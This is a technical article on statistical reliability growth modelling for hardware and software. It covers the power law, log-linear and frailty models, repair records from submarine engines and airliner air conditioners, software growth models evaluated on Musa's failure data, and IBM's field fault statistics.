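In 2015 a panel of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed how the Department of Defense used reliability growth models. The department usually estimated growth with the power law. For planning, the Army had since 2011 required major programmes to use PM2, which models the discovery and correction of individual faults. The panel saw both models as convenient frameworks but objected to imposing either without checking that its assumptions were plausible.

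One of the panel's criticisms was that reliability in Crow's model improves continuously along a smooth curve, even while testers are running the system and nobody is changing it. The panel considered a 1993 model by Sen and Bhattacharyya more plausible, because it keeps Duane's learning pattern but lets reliability rise only when the design changes. More broadly, the panel objected that hours of testing often predict reliability poorly and that the models generally leave out test conditions. For example, engineers might find and fix several faults in a cold-weather test, then see reliability fall when they test the improved system in hot weather. Adding new software modules partway through a programme can also lower reliability.

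The panel still accepted two uses of growth models. It considered them reasonable for budgeting test hours before development begins, when planners know too little about a system for any other method to be clearly better. For the power law, it recommended taking β from similar systems that had already completed their tests. During development, it found growth models appropriate for combining results from several tests and estimating current reliability, provided that someone checks the assumptions. It suspected that many programmes were using the models only to fit curves, which ordinary regression might do just as well.

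It did not support using the models to predict when a system would meet its requirement, or how reliable the system would be later, unless a comprehensive validation showed that such predictions worked. It expected that a validation would regularly show them failing "past the very near future".

In the five-failure example, the forecast quickly becomes useless even if the power law is exactly right. Extending the curve from hour 1,000 to hour 10,000 raises the estimated mean time between failures from 500 hours to about 2,000, but the two ends of the 95% interval for β give forecasts of 370 and 11,400 hours. These differ by a factor of 31, compared with a factor of six at the end of the test. This range reflects only the uncertainty in β and doesn't allow for any change in the test conditions or the engineers' effort.

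The Department of Defense handbook permits extrapolation if the test conditions and the effort to improve reliability stay the same and no large group of delayed fixes is introduced in the meantime. The panel's position is similar in principle. They disagree about how often real programmes meet those conditions, and the panel's examples of changing environments and added functions suggest that many do not.

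Crow's projection covers only the next step and does not assume that past growth will continue. The panel agreed that leaving out hidden faults makes projections too optimistic, which is the error Crow meant to correct. But it noted that there was no method for putting confidence limits on these projections, and that they rely on expert opinion about how well fixes will work. If a system falls well short of its requirement, a favourable projection is therefore weak evidence that the fixes have closed the gap, and more testing may be needed to find out.

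Official practice changed little in the following year. A notice in April 2016 validated the US Military's *MIL-HDBK-189 Revision C* (2011) for continued use, according to the handbook's catalogue entry. In June 2016, Warner, Avery and colleagues (2016), in *DOT&E Reliability Course*, told staff of the Pentagon's operational test office that the growth guidance in a new guidebook was "relatively unchanged". The office's own advice, DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, names PM2 and a planning version of Crow's extended model as ways to set a growth curve for hardware and for combined hardware and software systems. This is planning, which the panel had accepted, and it does not depend on a fitted curve being able to forecast a system's reliability years ahead.

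## A submarine engine and aircraft air conditioners in service

In a development test, engineers keep changing the design, and a β below 1 is taken to mean that their changes improved reliability. Once a machine is in service, its design is mostly fixed and the crew only keeps it running. β then describes how the machine ages, and a value above 1 usually means wear. The failure records of a submarine engine and of aircraft air conditioners, which statisticians have reanalysed for decades, show how much this interpretation can explain and two ways it can fail.

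### Halfbeak and Grampus

The number 4 main diesel engine of the submarine USS Halfbeak needed 71 unscheduled repairs in 25,518 operating hours. A power law fitted to the repair times has β = 2.76, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 3.4, well above the value of 1 that corresponds to a constant rate. The engine averaged one repair every 359 hours overall, but the fitted rate at the end of the record was one every 130 hours.

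Lindqvist and Rannestad, in *Monte Carlo Exact Goodness-of-fit Tests for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, describe the log-linear, or exponential, intensity e^(c + d·t) as the standard alternative to the power law. Its failure rate changes by the same factor every thousand hours, whereas a power law's changes by the same factor each time the operating time doubles. The log-linear intensity also starts above zero and always curves upwards, so *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) describes it as suitable for systems that deteriorate extremely fast.

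JMP's *Diesel Ship Engines Example* (2020) fits this curve to the Halfbeak engine. Its forecasts imply that the repair rate doubles about every 4,600 hours. The table compares these forecasts with the power law.

| Operating hours | Repairs recorded | Power law | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 19,000 | 17 | 31 | 26 |
| 25,518 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 30,000 | – | 111 | 140 |
| 80,000 | – | about 1,660 | 248,169 |

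The log-linear curve fits better: the recorded repair times are about 130 times as likely under it as under the power law. But it predicts that by 80,000 hours the engine would need 37 repairs an hour, which is absurd. JMP's conclusion that Halfbeak's engine will need many more repairs than one on USS Grampus, another submarine, doesn't depend on that figure, but the figure shouldn't be used for budgeting.

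Neither curve fits well around 19,000 hours, where repairs increase abruptly, according to JMP. The Cramér–von Mises statistic for the power law is above 0.7, compared with a 10% critical value of about 0.17. A model with two constant rates, one before hour 19,000 and one after, fits much better. The engine needed 17 repairs in its first 19,000 hours, or one every 1,118 hours, and 54 in the remaining 6,518, or one every 121. The repair times are almost 3,000 times as likely under this model as under the log-linear curve, although choosing the break after seeing the data gives the two-rate model an advantage.

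Within each period there is little sign of a trend. A power law fitted to the first 19,000 hours gives β = 1.31, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.00. After the jump, the average repair comes 3,200 hours into the period, almost exactly halfway. The engine certainly got worse, but the record looks more like a single event than the gradual ageing that a β of 2.76 suggests. A part may have been damaged around hour 19,000, the crew may have started running the engine harder, or someone may have started logging smaller jobs. The repair times alone can't distinguish these explanations.

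The Grampus engine shows hardly any trend. In the lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, Lindqvist (2015) fits M(t) = 2.06·t^1.22, with t in thousands of hours. With 56 repairs, the 95% interval for the exponent β is roughly 0.9 to 1.5, so the record is compatible with a constant rate. However, β does not measure how often an engine needs repair. By hour 15,000, the steady Grampus engine had needed about 55 repairs and the deteriorating Halfbeak engine only 12.

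Published forecasts for Grampus disagree, even when they use the same type of curve. JMP's log-linear fit predicts 418 repairs by 80,000 hours, and Lindqvist's predicts about 1,400. The fits seem to differ because they end the record at different times. Lindqvist's curve reaches 56 repairs at about hour 15,000, when the last repair took place, and JMP's reaches 56 at about hour 16,000. Including the final thousand hours, which had no repairs, cuts the growth parameter d from 0.038 to about 0.012 per thousand hours. It would also lower the power-law β from 1.22 to about 1.14.

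### Minimal repair and overhaul

The usual justification for fitting a Poisson process to such engines is minimal repair. ReliaSoft describes a complex system as a set of sockets, each holding one component. When a component fails, a mechanic replaces it, but the others keep their age. If a thousand parts contribute equally to an engine's failure rate, replacing one affects only a thousandth of that rate, so the engine is about as likely to fail as it was just before the breakdown.

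If this is exactly true, earlier failures don't affect the intensity, which at any age equals the hazard rate for a new engine's first failure. Each short interval of the engine's operating life has its own small chance of a failure, unaffected by what happened in the others. The failures therefore follow a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. The number of failures over a longer period is the sum of many independent rare events, so it has a Poisson distribution with a mean equal to the sum of their chances.

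The argument no longer holds if mechanics replace the whole engine after each failure, because the chance of a failure then depends on when the last one happened, and counts in neighbouring periods are not independent. Real repairs often fall between minimal repair and full replacement, particularly if one part causes most of the failures and the mechanic renews it each time. Statisticians represent such repairs by giving a system a "virtual age", the age of a never-failed system in the same condition. A minimal repair leaves the virtual age unchanged, a replacement sets it to zero, and an imperfect repair reduces it part of the way. In an early version by Brown and Proschan, each repair is a full renewal with probability p and minimal otherwise. Estimating p is easiest when the record identifies the type of each repair, but Lindqvist notes that real records rarely do.

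An overhaul renews much of a system at once, so ReliaSoft restarts the clock after each one, and β then describes ageing between overhauls. Leaving the clock running can hide wear. Suppose a machine has β = 2 and an average of four failures in its first 1,000 hours. Without overhauls, the expected number of failures in 10,000 hours is 400. If an overhaul every 1,000 hours makes the machine as good as new, the expected number is 40, spread evenly over the ten cycles. A power law fitted on the uninterrupted clock has β of about 1.1, which might lead a manager to cancel the overhauls that are keeping β low.

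β also determines whether an overhaul is worth its cost. ReliaSoft's rule is to overhaul when the current cost of repairs per hour has risen to the average cost per hour of the whole cycle, including the overhaul. For a power law, this happens when the expected number of repairs since the last overhaul reaches

R/(β − 1)

where R is the cost of an overhaul divided by the cost of a repair. If β is 1 or less, the rule never calls for an overhaul, because there is no wear to undo. With R = 20 and Halfbeak's β of 2.76, the answer is 11.4 repairs, which the fitted curve reaches at about hour 13,100. But if the repair rate was really constant until hour 19,000, an overhaul at hour 13,100 would have bought very little. The rule depends on the rate rising in the way the curve describes, and a significant β alone doesn't establish that.

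### Proschan's air conditioners

The second record covers the air conditioning systems on 17 Boeing 720 airliners. The statistician Frank Proschan analysed it in a 1963 paper, reprinted as Proschan (2000), *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*. When he pooled the intervals between failures from all the aircraft, the hazard rate seemed to fall, as though an air conditioner became less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last repair. This is surprising because wear should make a machine more likely to fail.

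Proschan first tested each aircraft's intervals for a trend and found no significant trend when he combined the results. He then tested whether all the intervals could have come from a single exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, using a test designed to detect a falling hazard rate. The p-value was 0.007. He concluded that each aircraft had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between aircraft. Mixing exponential distributions with different rates always produces a falling hazard rate.

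Take ten aircraft that fail 0.02 times per hour and ten that fail 0.005 times per hour, and suppose that each flies for 1,000 hours. The first group has about 200 failures and the second about 50. Ignoring the unfinished intervals at the end, an analyst who pools the intervals between failures gets the following:

| Hours since last failure | Intervals still running, first group | Intervals still running, second group | Pooled hazard rate per hour |
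|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 0.0170 |
| 100 | 27 | 30 | 0.0121 |
| 200 | 3.7 | 18.4 | 0.0075 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.0056 |

The pooled hazard rate falls by two thirds, although each aircraft's rate is constant. Short intervals come mostly from the unreliable aircraft, so the intervals longer than 200 hours come mostly from the reliable ones. A Weibull distribution with the same mean and spread as the pooled intervals has a shape of about 0.70. Someone who mistook this shape for the β of a power-law process would report that the fleet was improving.

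The failure intensity over operating time, by contrast, is constant. From 0 to 1,000 hours, the expected rate is 0.25 failures per hour for the twenty aircraft together, or 0.0125 per aircraft, so the expected counts give β = 1. The rate stays constant because unreliable aircraft are repaired and remain in the sample, whereas their intervals drop out of the hazard calculation as soon as they end. More generally, if the expected number of failures of system j by time t is a_j·t^β, and every system is observed from zero to the same time, the expected total is (a_1 + a_2 + …)·t^β. Differences among the a_j therefore change the scale of the total but not β.

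This protection disappears if the mix of systems under observation changes. If the operator retires the ten unreliable aircraft after 500 hours and flies the others for 1,000, the average failure rate per aircraft in service drops from 0.0125 to 0.005 at hour 500. A common power law fitted to the expected failures gives β of about 0.83, but this apparent improvement comes entirely from the retirements. The same problem occurs in calendar time when new aircraft join a fleet. If the unreliable group flies alone at first, failures per flying hour drop from 0.02 to 0.0125 when the reliable group joins.

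Pooling distorts the hazard rate whenever the systems have different rates, even if they are all observed for the same time. It distorts the intensity only when the mix of systems under observation changes, for example through retirements, late arrivals or records of different lengths. Differences in level between systems do not distort β if they are unrelated to how long, or when, each system is observed.

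### Giving each system its own level

Analysts who know why systems differ can group them by that cause and fit a curve to each group. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) groups paint defects by ship and compartment because exposure and protection vary between compartments. Grouping leaves fewer failures for each curve, and it doesn't help when the reason for the differences is unknown.

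A frailty model handles unknown differences by adding a random multiplier. System j expects

M_j(t) = A_j·a·t^β

failures by time t, where A_j is constant for that system and varies between systems with mean 1 and variance δ. A system with A_j = 1.5 fails 50% more often than average at every age. Analysts usually assume that the multipliers have a gamma distribution, mainly because the mathematics is convenient. If δ is zero, all the systems are alike and the model becomes an ordinary power-law process.

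The likelihood averages over the possible values of A_j, so the model can estimate how much the systems differ without deciding in advance which are bad. Across the fleet, the variance of the failure count is M + δ·M², where M is the average expected count, instead of the Poisson value M. The model also gives an estimate for each system. After n failures, the expected value of its multiplier is

(n + 1/δ)/(M + 1/δ)

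With δ = 0.11, an aircraft that has failed 20 times when the fleet average is 10 gets a multiplier of 1.52, not 2, because some of its extra failures are probably due to chance.

*A Simulation Study of Statistical Inference in Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Asfaw, 2013) shows that if all the systems are observed from zero to the same time, the estimate of β is the same with or without a frailty term. When the records have different lengths, the term can change the estimate a great deal. In the example with the early retirements, giving each aircraft its own level restores β to 1.

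Lindqvist fitted a frailty model to Proschan's data, with a power-law trend common to all the aircraft. The estimated variance of the frailty was 0.11, so a typical aircraft's failure rate was about a third above or below average. This supports Proschan's explanation. Lindqvist also tried a Weibull distribution for the intervals instead of an exponential one, but it did not usefully improve the model. The trend had an exponent of 1.16, and a test against a constant rate gave a p-value of 0.022.

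The air conditioners may therefore have been wearing out slowly, the opposite of what the pooled hazard rate suggested. Both the evidence and the effect are modest. With an exponent of 1.16, the failure rate rises by about 12% each time the operating time doubles. Proschan's test may have missed the trend because it used only the order of the intervals on each aircraft, while Lindqvist's fit assumed a particular form of trend and estimated it from the whole fleet.

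A large δ doesn't prove that some systems were worse from the start. Perhaps every aircraft was identical when new, and each failure or clumsy repair made the next failure more likely. In a gamma frailty model, the expected intensity after n failures is

a·β·t^(β−1)·(1 + δ·n)/(1 + δ·M(t))

which rises in proportion to 1 + δ·n. Asfaw compared this with a model in which each failure directly multiplies the intensity by a factor of the same form, and found the two approaches very similar. Separating them requires other evidence, such as inspection of the aircraft before their first failure.

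### Lifetime methods on repair records

A central theme of Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold's 1984 book on repairable systems was the confusion between lifetimes and repair records. According to Lindqvist, they complained that researchers and practitioners did not recognise the difference between the statistics of repairable systems and those of components that fail only once. They mainly criticised treating times between failures as independent draws from one distribution without checking for a trend. The terminology contributes to the confusion because, as NIST notes, people still use "failure rate" and "hazard rate" interchangeably. NIST considers it incorrect to apply either term to a repairable system.

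Suppose one machine runs for 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours between successive failures, and another has the same intervals in reverse order. Any lifetime distribution, such as the Weibull, fits both sets of intervals identically because the fit ignores their order. A power-law process fitted up to the last failure gives β = 0.63 for the first machine, which is failing less often over time, and β = 4.75 for the second, which is failing more often.

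The Halfbeak engine's intervals between repairs are a mixture of long ones from before the jump and short ones from after it, much like intervals from reliable and unreliable aircraft. A Weibull distribution with the same mean and spread has a shape of about 0.65, which implies that the hazard rate falls with time since the last repair. The power law fitted to the same engine has β = 2.76. An analyst who used the Weibull fit to judge whether the engine was ageing would conclude that it was improving, although its repair rate had risen ninefold.

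The common procedure that Lindqvist describes therefore starts by testing the intervals for a trend in their original order. If there is none, the analyst can treat them as independent lifetimes; otherwise, the usual choice is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. The standard trend tests compare the record with a constant-rate Poisson process, so they can also give a significant result when the intervals are very irregular but have no trend. Lewis and Robinson proposed correcting for this by dividing the statistic of one such test, the Laplace test, by the ratio of the intervals' standard deviation to their mean. For Halfbeak, this ratio is 1.6, and the correction reduces the statistic from about 7.5 to 4.7. This is still well above 1.96, the usual threshold at the 5% level, so the engine's deterioration remains beyond reasonable doubt.

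## Software test records and the contest between growth models

A program's instructions do not wear out with use, as the parts of an engine or an air conditioner can, so a rising failure intensity must come from something other than age, such as new code or harder use. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, explains that hardware fails mainly because parts deteriorate, while software fails because of design faults, which do not recur once fixed. This is a first approximation, since some fixes are incomplete and programmers sometimes reintroduce old faults by mistake.

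A fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is the misbehaviour it causes. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, lists three events that must happen before a user sees anything wrong: a developer writes the mistake, a user supplies input that triggers it, and the effect spreads far enough through the system to become visible. A fault can therefore remain in a program for years without causing a failure, and the timing of failures depends heavily on what users do.

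Fixing a program also differs from repairing an engine. A successful fix removes the cause of the failure for good, so it is more than a minimal repair, but the other faults remain, so the program is not as good as new. Duane had started from a line on log-log paper, but software modellers could start from the faults themselves and ask how much each fix lowers the failure rate.

### What each fix does to the failure rate

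Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first software growth models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each one causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. After i − 1 fixes, the failure rate is

(N − i + 1)·φ

and it stays at that level until the next failure. Every fix lowers the rate by the same amount, φ, and the rate reaches zero after N fixes.

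Goel and Okumoto turned this idea into a nonhomogeneous Poisson process in 1979. A fault with rate φ has a chance of 1 − e^(−φt) of causing a failure by time t. If the number of faults at the start is itself a Poisson variable with mean N, the expected number of failures is

M(t) = N·[1 − e^(−φt)]

Goel and Okumoto's model is the finite-failure Weibull model with θ3 = 1. For given values of N and φ, the expected number of faults left at time t is N·e^(−φt) regardless of how many have been found, whereas in Jelinski and Moranda's model each fault found reduces the number left by one.

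Both models assume that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. If some faults cause failures far more often than others, testers tend to find those first, so later fixes reduce the failure rate less than earlier ones. Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, built this into a 1981 model by giving each fault its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution.

Musa and Okumoto reached a similar pattern in 1984 without counting faults. They assumed that the failure intensity falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far:

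dM/dt = λ0·e^(−θ·M)

where λ0 is the initial intensity. Multiplying both sides by e^(θM) and integrating from zero gives (e^(θM) − 1)/θ = λ0·t, so

M(t) = (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ0·θ·t)

The models differ most clearly in how many failures it takes to halve the intensity. In Goel and Okumoto's model with N = 100, the first halving takes 50 expected failures, the second 25 and the third 12.5. In Musa and Okumoto's, every halving takes the same number, (ln 2)/θ. In a power law with β = 0.5, the cumulative count has to double each time, so if the intensity halves between the 10th and 20th expected failures, it halves again by the 40th and again by the 80th. Of the three, the power law therefore predicts the least improvement from further debugging.

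The Gompertz model, which Merkel later tried on self-driving cars, allows the intensity to rise before it falls, as it might while testers are still learning how to find faults. Its expected count is

M(t) = A·k^(b^t)

where A is the eventual total, and k and b lie between 0 and 1. The intensity peaks when the count reaches A/e, about 37% of the total, provided that the count starts below that level. At t = 0 the formula gives A·k failures instead of none, which is awkward if k is not small.

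| Model | Expected failures in the long run | How the intensity eventually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | level off at N | exponentially |
| Gompertz | level off at A | exponentially |
| Musa–Okumoto | grow without limit, as ln t | as 1/t |
| Power law with β < 1 | grow without limit, as t^β | as 1/t^(1−β) |

### Musa's failure records

In 1979, John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published failure records from a series of software projects, and researchers have used them to compare growth models ever since. The best-known record, System 1, lists 136 failures in about 88,700 seconds (25 hours) of execution time. The first ten failures came within ten minutes, and the last ten took almost seven hours.

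A power law fitted to the whole record has β = 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.56. By the standards of hardware tests, a growth slope of 0.52 is very good. But two other models fitted to the same failures give quite different forecasts:

| Model | Current mean time between failures (seconds) | Expected failures if testing lasts as long again |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,360 | 54 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 2,150 | 29 |
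| Goel–Okumoto | 4,250 | 7 |

The last 20 failures came 1,760 seconds apart on average. This suggests that the power law's estimate is too low and Goel and Okumoto's too high, although an average of 20 intervals can easily be off by a fifth or more. The three forecasts range from 7 failures to 54, which is too wide a range to help a manager much in deciding whether to release the program.

Test records also give reason to distrust estimates of the number of remaining faults. In *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, a doctoral thesis from City University, Abdel-Ghaly (1986) refitted Jelinski and Moranda's model as failures accumulated. The model estimated a total of 77 faults after 60 failures, 99 after 80, and 106 after 100, but testers eventually found 136 in all. Each estimate implied that testing was nearly finished, probably because the model assumes that later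 fixes reduce the failure rate as much as earlier ones.

### Execution time and calendar time

Musa's times include only the seconds the processor spent running the program. A program cannot fail when it isn't running, so failure rates measured in calendar time reflect changes in the testers' schedule as well as changes in the software.

Suppose a program fails once per hour of execution and nobody fixes anything. Testers run it for eight hours a day for ten days and then for two hours a day for another ten. The expected number of failures is 80 by day 10 and 100 by day 20. A power law through those two points has

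β = ln(100/80) / ln 2 = 0.32

which would be an extraordinary growth slope of 0.68 for a program that has not changed at all. If the light testing came first, β would be 2.32 and the program would seem to be falling apart. In execution time, β is 1 in both cases. For cars, Merkel chose distance driven for a similar reason, because the early road tests were irregular and filled only a small part of each month.

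Execution time does not solve the whole problem, since an hour of testing may cause many more failures than an hour of ordinary use. Managers want testers to find as many faults as possible, and imitating customers may be a poor way to do that. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) therefore asks how a model fitted to test failures relates to the failures customers encounter. If the testers keep the same habits, a growth curve may still forecast the next week of testing well, but using it to predict failures after release would need a separate argument.

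### Judging a model by its next prediction

According to Shape of Code, every early paper on software reliability in the 1970s introduced its own model and showed how closely it matched a small set of failures. *Software reliability prediction* (Chan, 1986), another City University thesis, cites a 1981 survey that found more than 40 models. Good fits were therefore easy to get and did not help engineers choose between forecasts.

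In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) gave up looking for the best model in general and proposed tools that let users decide which predictions to trust for their own program. For System 1, they fitted each model to the first 35 failures and predicted the time to the 36th, then added the 36th to the data and predicted the 37th, and so on to the end of the record. This gives 101 predictions for each model, each based only on the failures a user would have seen by then.

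Such a test compares whole prediction systems. Chan describes a prediction system as a model, a method of estimating its parameters, and a way of turning the estimates into a forecast, and any of the three can spoil the result. The usual method puts the maximum-likelihood estimates into the model as though they were exact. A Bayesian analysis instead averages the forecasts over all plausible parameter values, giving more weight to those that agree with the data and with earlier experience.

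In the mid-1980s, Kyparisis and Singpurwalla used Bayesian methods with the power law to measure software reliability growth and predict failures. They called the model by its older name, the Weibull process. For a test of fixed length, a prior proportional to 1/(a·β) reproduces Crow's interval for β, so the 1,000-hour test with five failures again gives 0.13 to 0.82. If earlier projects suggest a β of about 0.6, and an engineer gives that experience the weight of ten failures, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 15/29.2 = 0.51 and the interval narrows to between 0.29 and 0.80. This improves the estimate only if the earlier projects resemble the new one.

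### The u-plot, the y-plot and prequential likelihood

Before each failure, a prediction system gives a probability distribution for the waiting time. After the failure, we calculate u, the probability that the system had given to a wait no longer than the actual one. If the predictions are right, the u values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half fall below 0.5.

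The last wait in System 1 was 4,116 seconds. A power law fitted to the first 135 failures gave a 96% chance of a failure within that time, so u = 0.96. Jelinski and Moranda's model estimated that about seven faults remained and predicted a longer wait, so its u was about 0.63. One value is weak evidence, but a long run of high values means failures keep arriving later than predicted, so the predictions are too pessimistic, while a run of low values means they are too optimistic.

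A u-plot graphs the share of u values at or below each level against that level. Perfect predictions give a line close to the diagonal. The largest vertical gap between the plot and the diagonal, known as the Kolmogorov distance, measures how far the predictions are off. With 101 predictions, a gap above about 0.135 is significant at the 5% level. On System 1, Jelinski and Moranda's model had a gap of 0.19, mostly on the optimistic side, and the power law had a gap of 0.16, mostly on the pessimistic side. Littlewood's 1981 model had a gap of 0.08.

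A u-plot can look good even if the errors change over time, because early optimism may cancel late pessimism. The y-plot checks for this by keeping the predictions in their original order. Each u is transformed to −ln(1 − u), which averages 1 if the predictions are right. The running total of these values, divided by the final total, should rise in a nearly straight line, and a bend shows that the bias has changed. For Jelinski and Moranda's model on System 1, 24 of the 55 u values before about the 90th failure were above 0.5, close to the expected half. Afterwards only 10 of 46 were above 0.5. The model had become much too optimistic at a time when a manager might have been considering release.

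Neither plot reveals when predictions are right on average but fluctuate widely. D. R. Miller, another statistician, showed this with a deliberately crude method that takes the average of the last two waits as the expected length of the next. On System 1, its gaps on the two plots were 0.078 and 0.069, both smaller than those of Jelinski and Moranda's model, although Abdel-Ghaly considered its predictions clearly worthless.

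Prequential likelihood can catch this kind of error. It is the product of the probability densities that a system had assigned to the actual wait before each failure in the record. A biased or erratic system will often assign low densities to the actual waits, which lowers its product. The ratio of two systems' products shows how strongly the record supports one over the other. By this measure, even Jelinski and Moranda's model beat Miller's method by a factor of about six million.

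The final wait of 4,116 seconds illustrates how each prediction contributes to the score. The power law assigned it a density of 0.000032 per second and Jelinski and Moranda's model assigned it 0.000089, so this failure favoured their model by a factor of 2.8. Over all 101 predictions, however, the score favoured the power law by a factor of about 140.

### Where the power law ranked

In a thesis, Abdel-Ghaly compared ten prediction systems on 18 records of times between failures, including nine of Musa's. The table gives the results for three models on the records Abdel-Ghaly examined most closely. The figure after each rank is the best system's prequential likelihood divided by the model's, so 1 would mean a tie for first place.

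| Record | Failures | Power law | Jelinski–Moranda | Goel–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musa System 1 | 136 | 7th (50) | 9th (7,300) | 8th (1,300) |
| System B10 | 86 | 9th (11) | 6th (2.4) | 10th (4,900) |
| British Aerospace | 207 | 10th (58) | 6th (1.8) | 5th (1.8) |

The power law did not rank first on any of the 18 records. Its best result was third, on Musa's System 3, and it ranked ninth or tenth on ten records. Many engineers had come to trust the model in hardware tests, but it did poorly here, though its rivals from software were not clearly better. The power law beat Goel and Okumoto's model on 13 of the 18 records and Jelinski and Moranda's on seven.

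On three of those seven, Jelinski and Moranda's model estimated at some point that no faults remained, and then the program failed again. The model had given that failure zero probability, so its prequential likelihood fell to zero. This can't happen with a power law, because its intensity never reaches zero. The power law is also less sensitive to a single odd observation. When Abdel-Ghaly removed one extremely long wait from a record called MDSIM, Jelinski and Moranda's model rose from ninth place to fifth, while the power law's predictions hardly changed and it stayed tenth.

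The power law's predictions changed smoothly from one failure to the next, but they tended to understate how reliable the program had become. This is consistent with the model's assumption that each halving of the failure intensity takes more failures than the last, which was too pessimistic for many of these programs. Goel and Okumoto's model often overstated reliability.

A version of Littlewood's model that used Bayesian estimates did best overall, taking first or joint first place on seven records. Abdel-Ghaly saw the weak results of the equal-fault models as strong evidence that some faults cause failures more often than others. Such differences can also produce something close to a power law, as IBM's field records later suggest. Even the best system was not safe to use everywhere, since it came eighth on a record from Braun and Paine, although all ten systems were close together there.

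Chan used seven datasets to compare nine models, including the power law and Musa and Okumoto's model, which was not among the ten. Chan again found no way to tell in advance, from what was known about the software, which model would be best.

### Correcting a biased forecast

A prediction system that is wrong in a consistent way can still be useful, because its past errors show how to correct the next forecast. Suppose a power law has been too pessimistic, and only 35% of past failures arrived by the time at which it had given a 50% chance of failure. If it now gives a 50% chance of failure within 900 seconds, the corrected chance is 35%. In general, let F(t) be the system's probability of a failure within time t, and let G(p) be the share of its past u values at or below p. The recalibrated probability is

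F*(t) = G(F(t))

so the old u-plot serves as the correction curve. Only predictions made before the current one go into G, which means that the corrected forecasts can face the same tests as the originals.

Keiller and Littlewood introduced this method in 1984, joining the points of the u-plot with straight lines. Chan found that it often improved the u-plots and y-plots but not always the prequential likelihood. The slope of the correction curve changed abruptly at every join, which put jumps into the predicted density. Replacing the straight lines with a smooth curve gave forecasts at least as good, without the added noise.

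Recalibration needs a bias that stays roughly constant, so it suits a model with a bad u-plot and a good y-plot. The power law has this combination on several of Abdel-Ghaly's records, including the British Aerospace one, where the thesis named it as a candidate for correction. Recalibration would do little for Jelinski and Moranda's model on System 1, because the model's predictions were reasonable at first and became too optimistic later. Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, therefore claims an improvement only in certain circumstances.

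### Choosing a model for one program

Abdel-Ghaly advises running several prediction systems on the same record and using whichever has been predicting it accurately. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply the same policy to Waymo's cars, relying on no single growth model and recalibrating the forecasts.

Sometimes none of the systems should be used. Prequential likelihood only ranks them against each other, so one always comes first, even when all of them predict badly. On four of the 18 records, Abdel-Ghaly judged that no system's predictions could be trusted. In one of these, the waits suddenly lengthened about 20 predictions into the test, and every wait after that was at least three times as long as the longest before it. Something about the program or the testing had evidently changed, and no smooth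 curve could have predicted the change.

A model that predicts the next failure well may still be poor at longer forecasts. Abdel-Ghaly warns against assuming that a prediction system which estimates current reliability well can also predict how much testing a program needs to reach a target. For System 1, the power law and Goel and Okumoto's model differ by a factor of three on the current time between failures, but by a factor of eight on the number of failures in the next 25 hours of execution. An engineer who wants the longer forecast therefore has to test predictions of that length on the earlier part of the record, and a short record allows few such tests.

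## IBM's field records and why software faults can produce a power law

Edward Adams of IBM wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for software faults that had not yet caused them trouble. Preventive fixes take work to prepare and install, and some introduce new faults. In 1984 he published an analysis of nine of IBM's most widely used products, including the MVS operating system. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), the analysis covered faults that customers reported from 1975 to 1980.

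Adams assumed that each fault causes failures at random, at its own characteristic rate, and estimated how many faults had each rate. The estimates can reach far beyond the length of the study because many customers ran the same programs. If 5,000 customers use a product for a year, a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will appear about once. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint the results in eight classes, with these averages over the nine products:

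| Average years of use between failures | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

In every product, the rarest class held about a third of the faults (between 31% and 35%). These faults cause less than 1% of failures, so Ladkin is wrong to infer that testing can find only the faults behind two thirds of failures.

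Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from a small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. The two classes with the highest failure rates contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 54% of the failures. He thought that once a product had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would usually do better to wait for a problem and then install the fix. Someone who runs a program for ten years has a 1 in 500 chance of meeting a particular fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average. Installing the fix in advance makes things worse if the fix is more likely than that to cause an equally serious problem.

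### From unequal rates to a power law

Faults with higher failure rates cause proportionally more of the failures. By Adams's figures, the fault behind a typical failure has about 30 times the failure rate of a fault chosen at random. Cobb and Mills put this ratio at 21, but they did not divide by the average rate, so their figure would change if they measured time in years instead of thousands of months.

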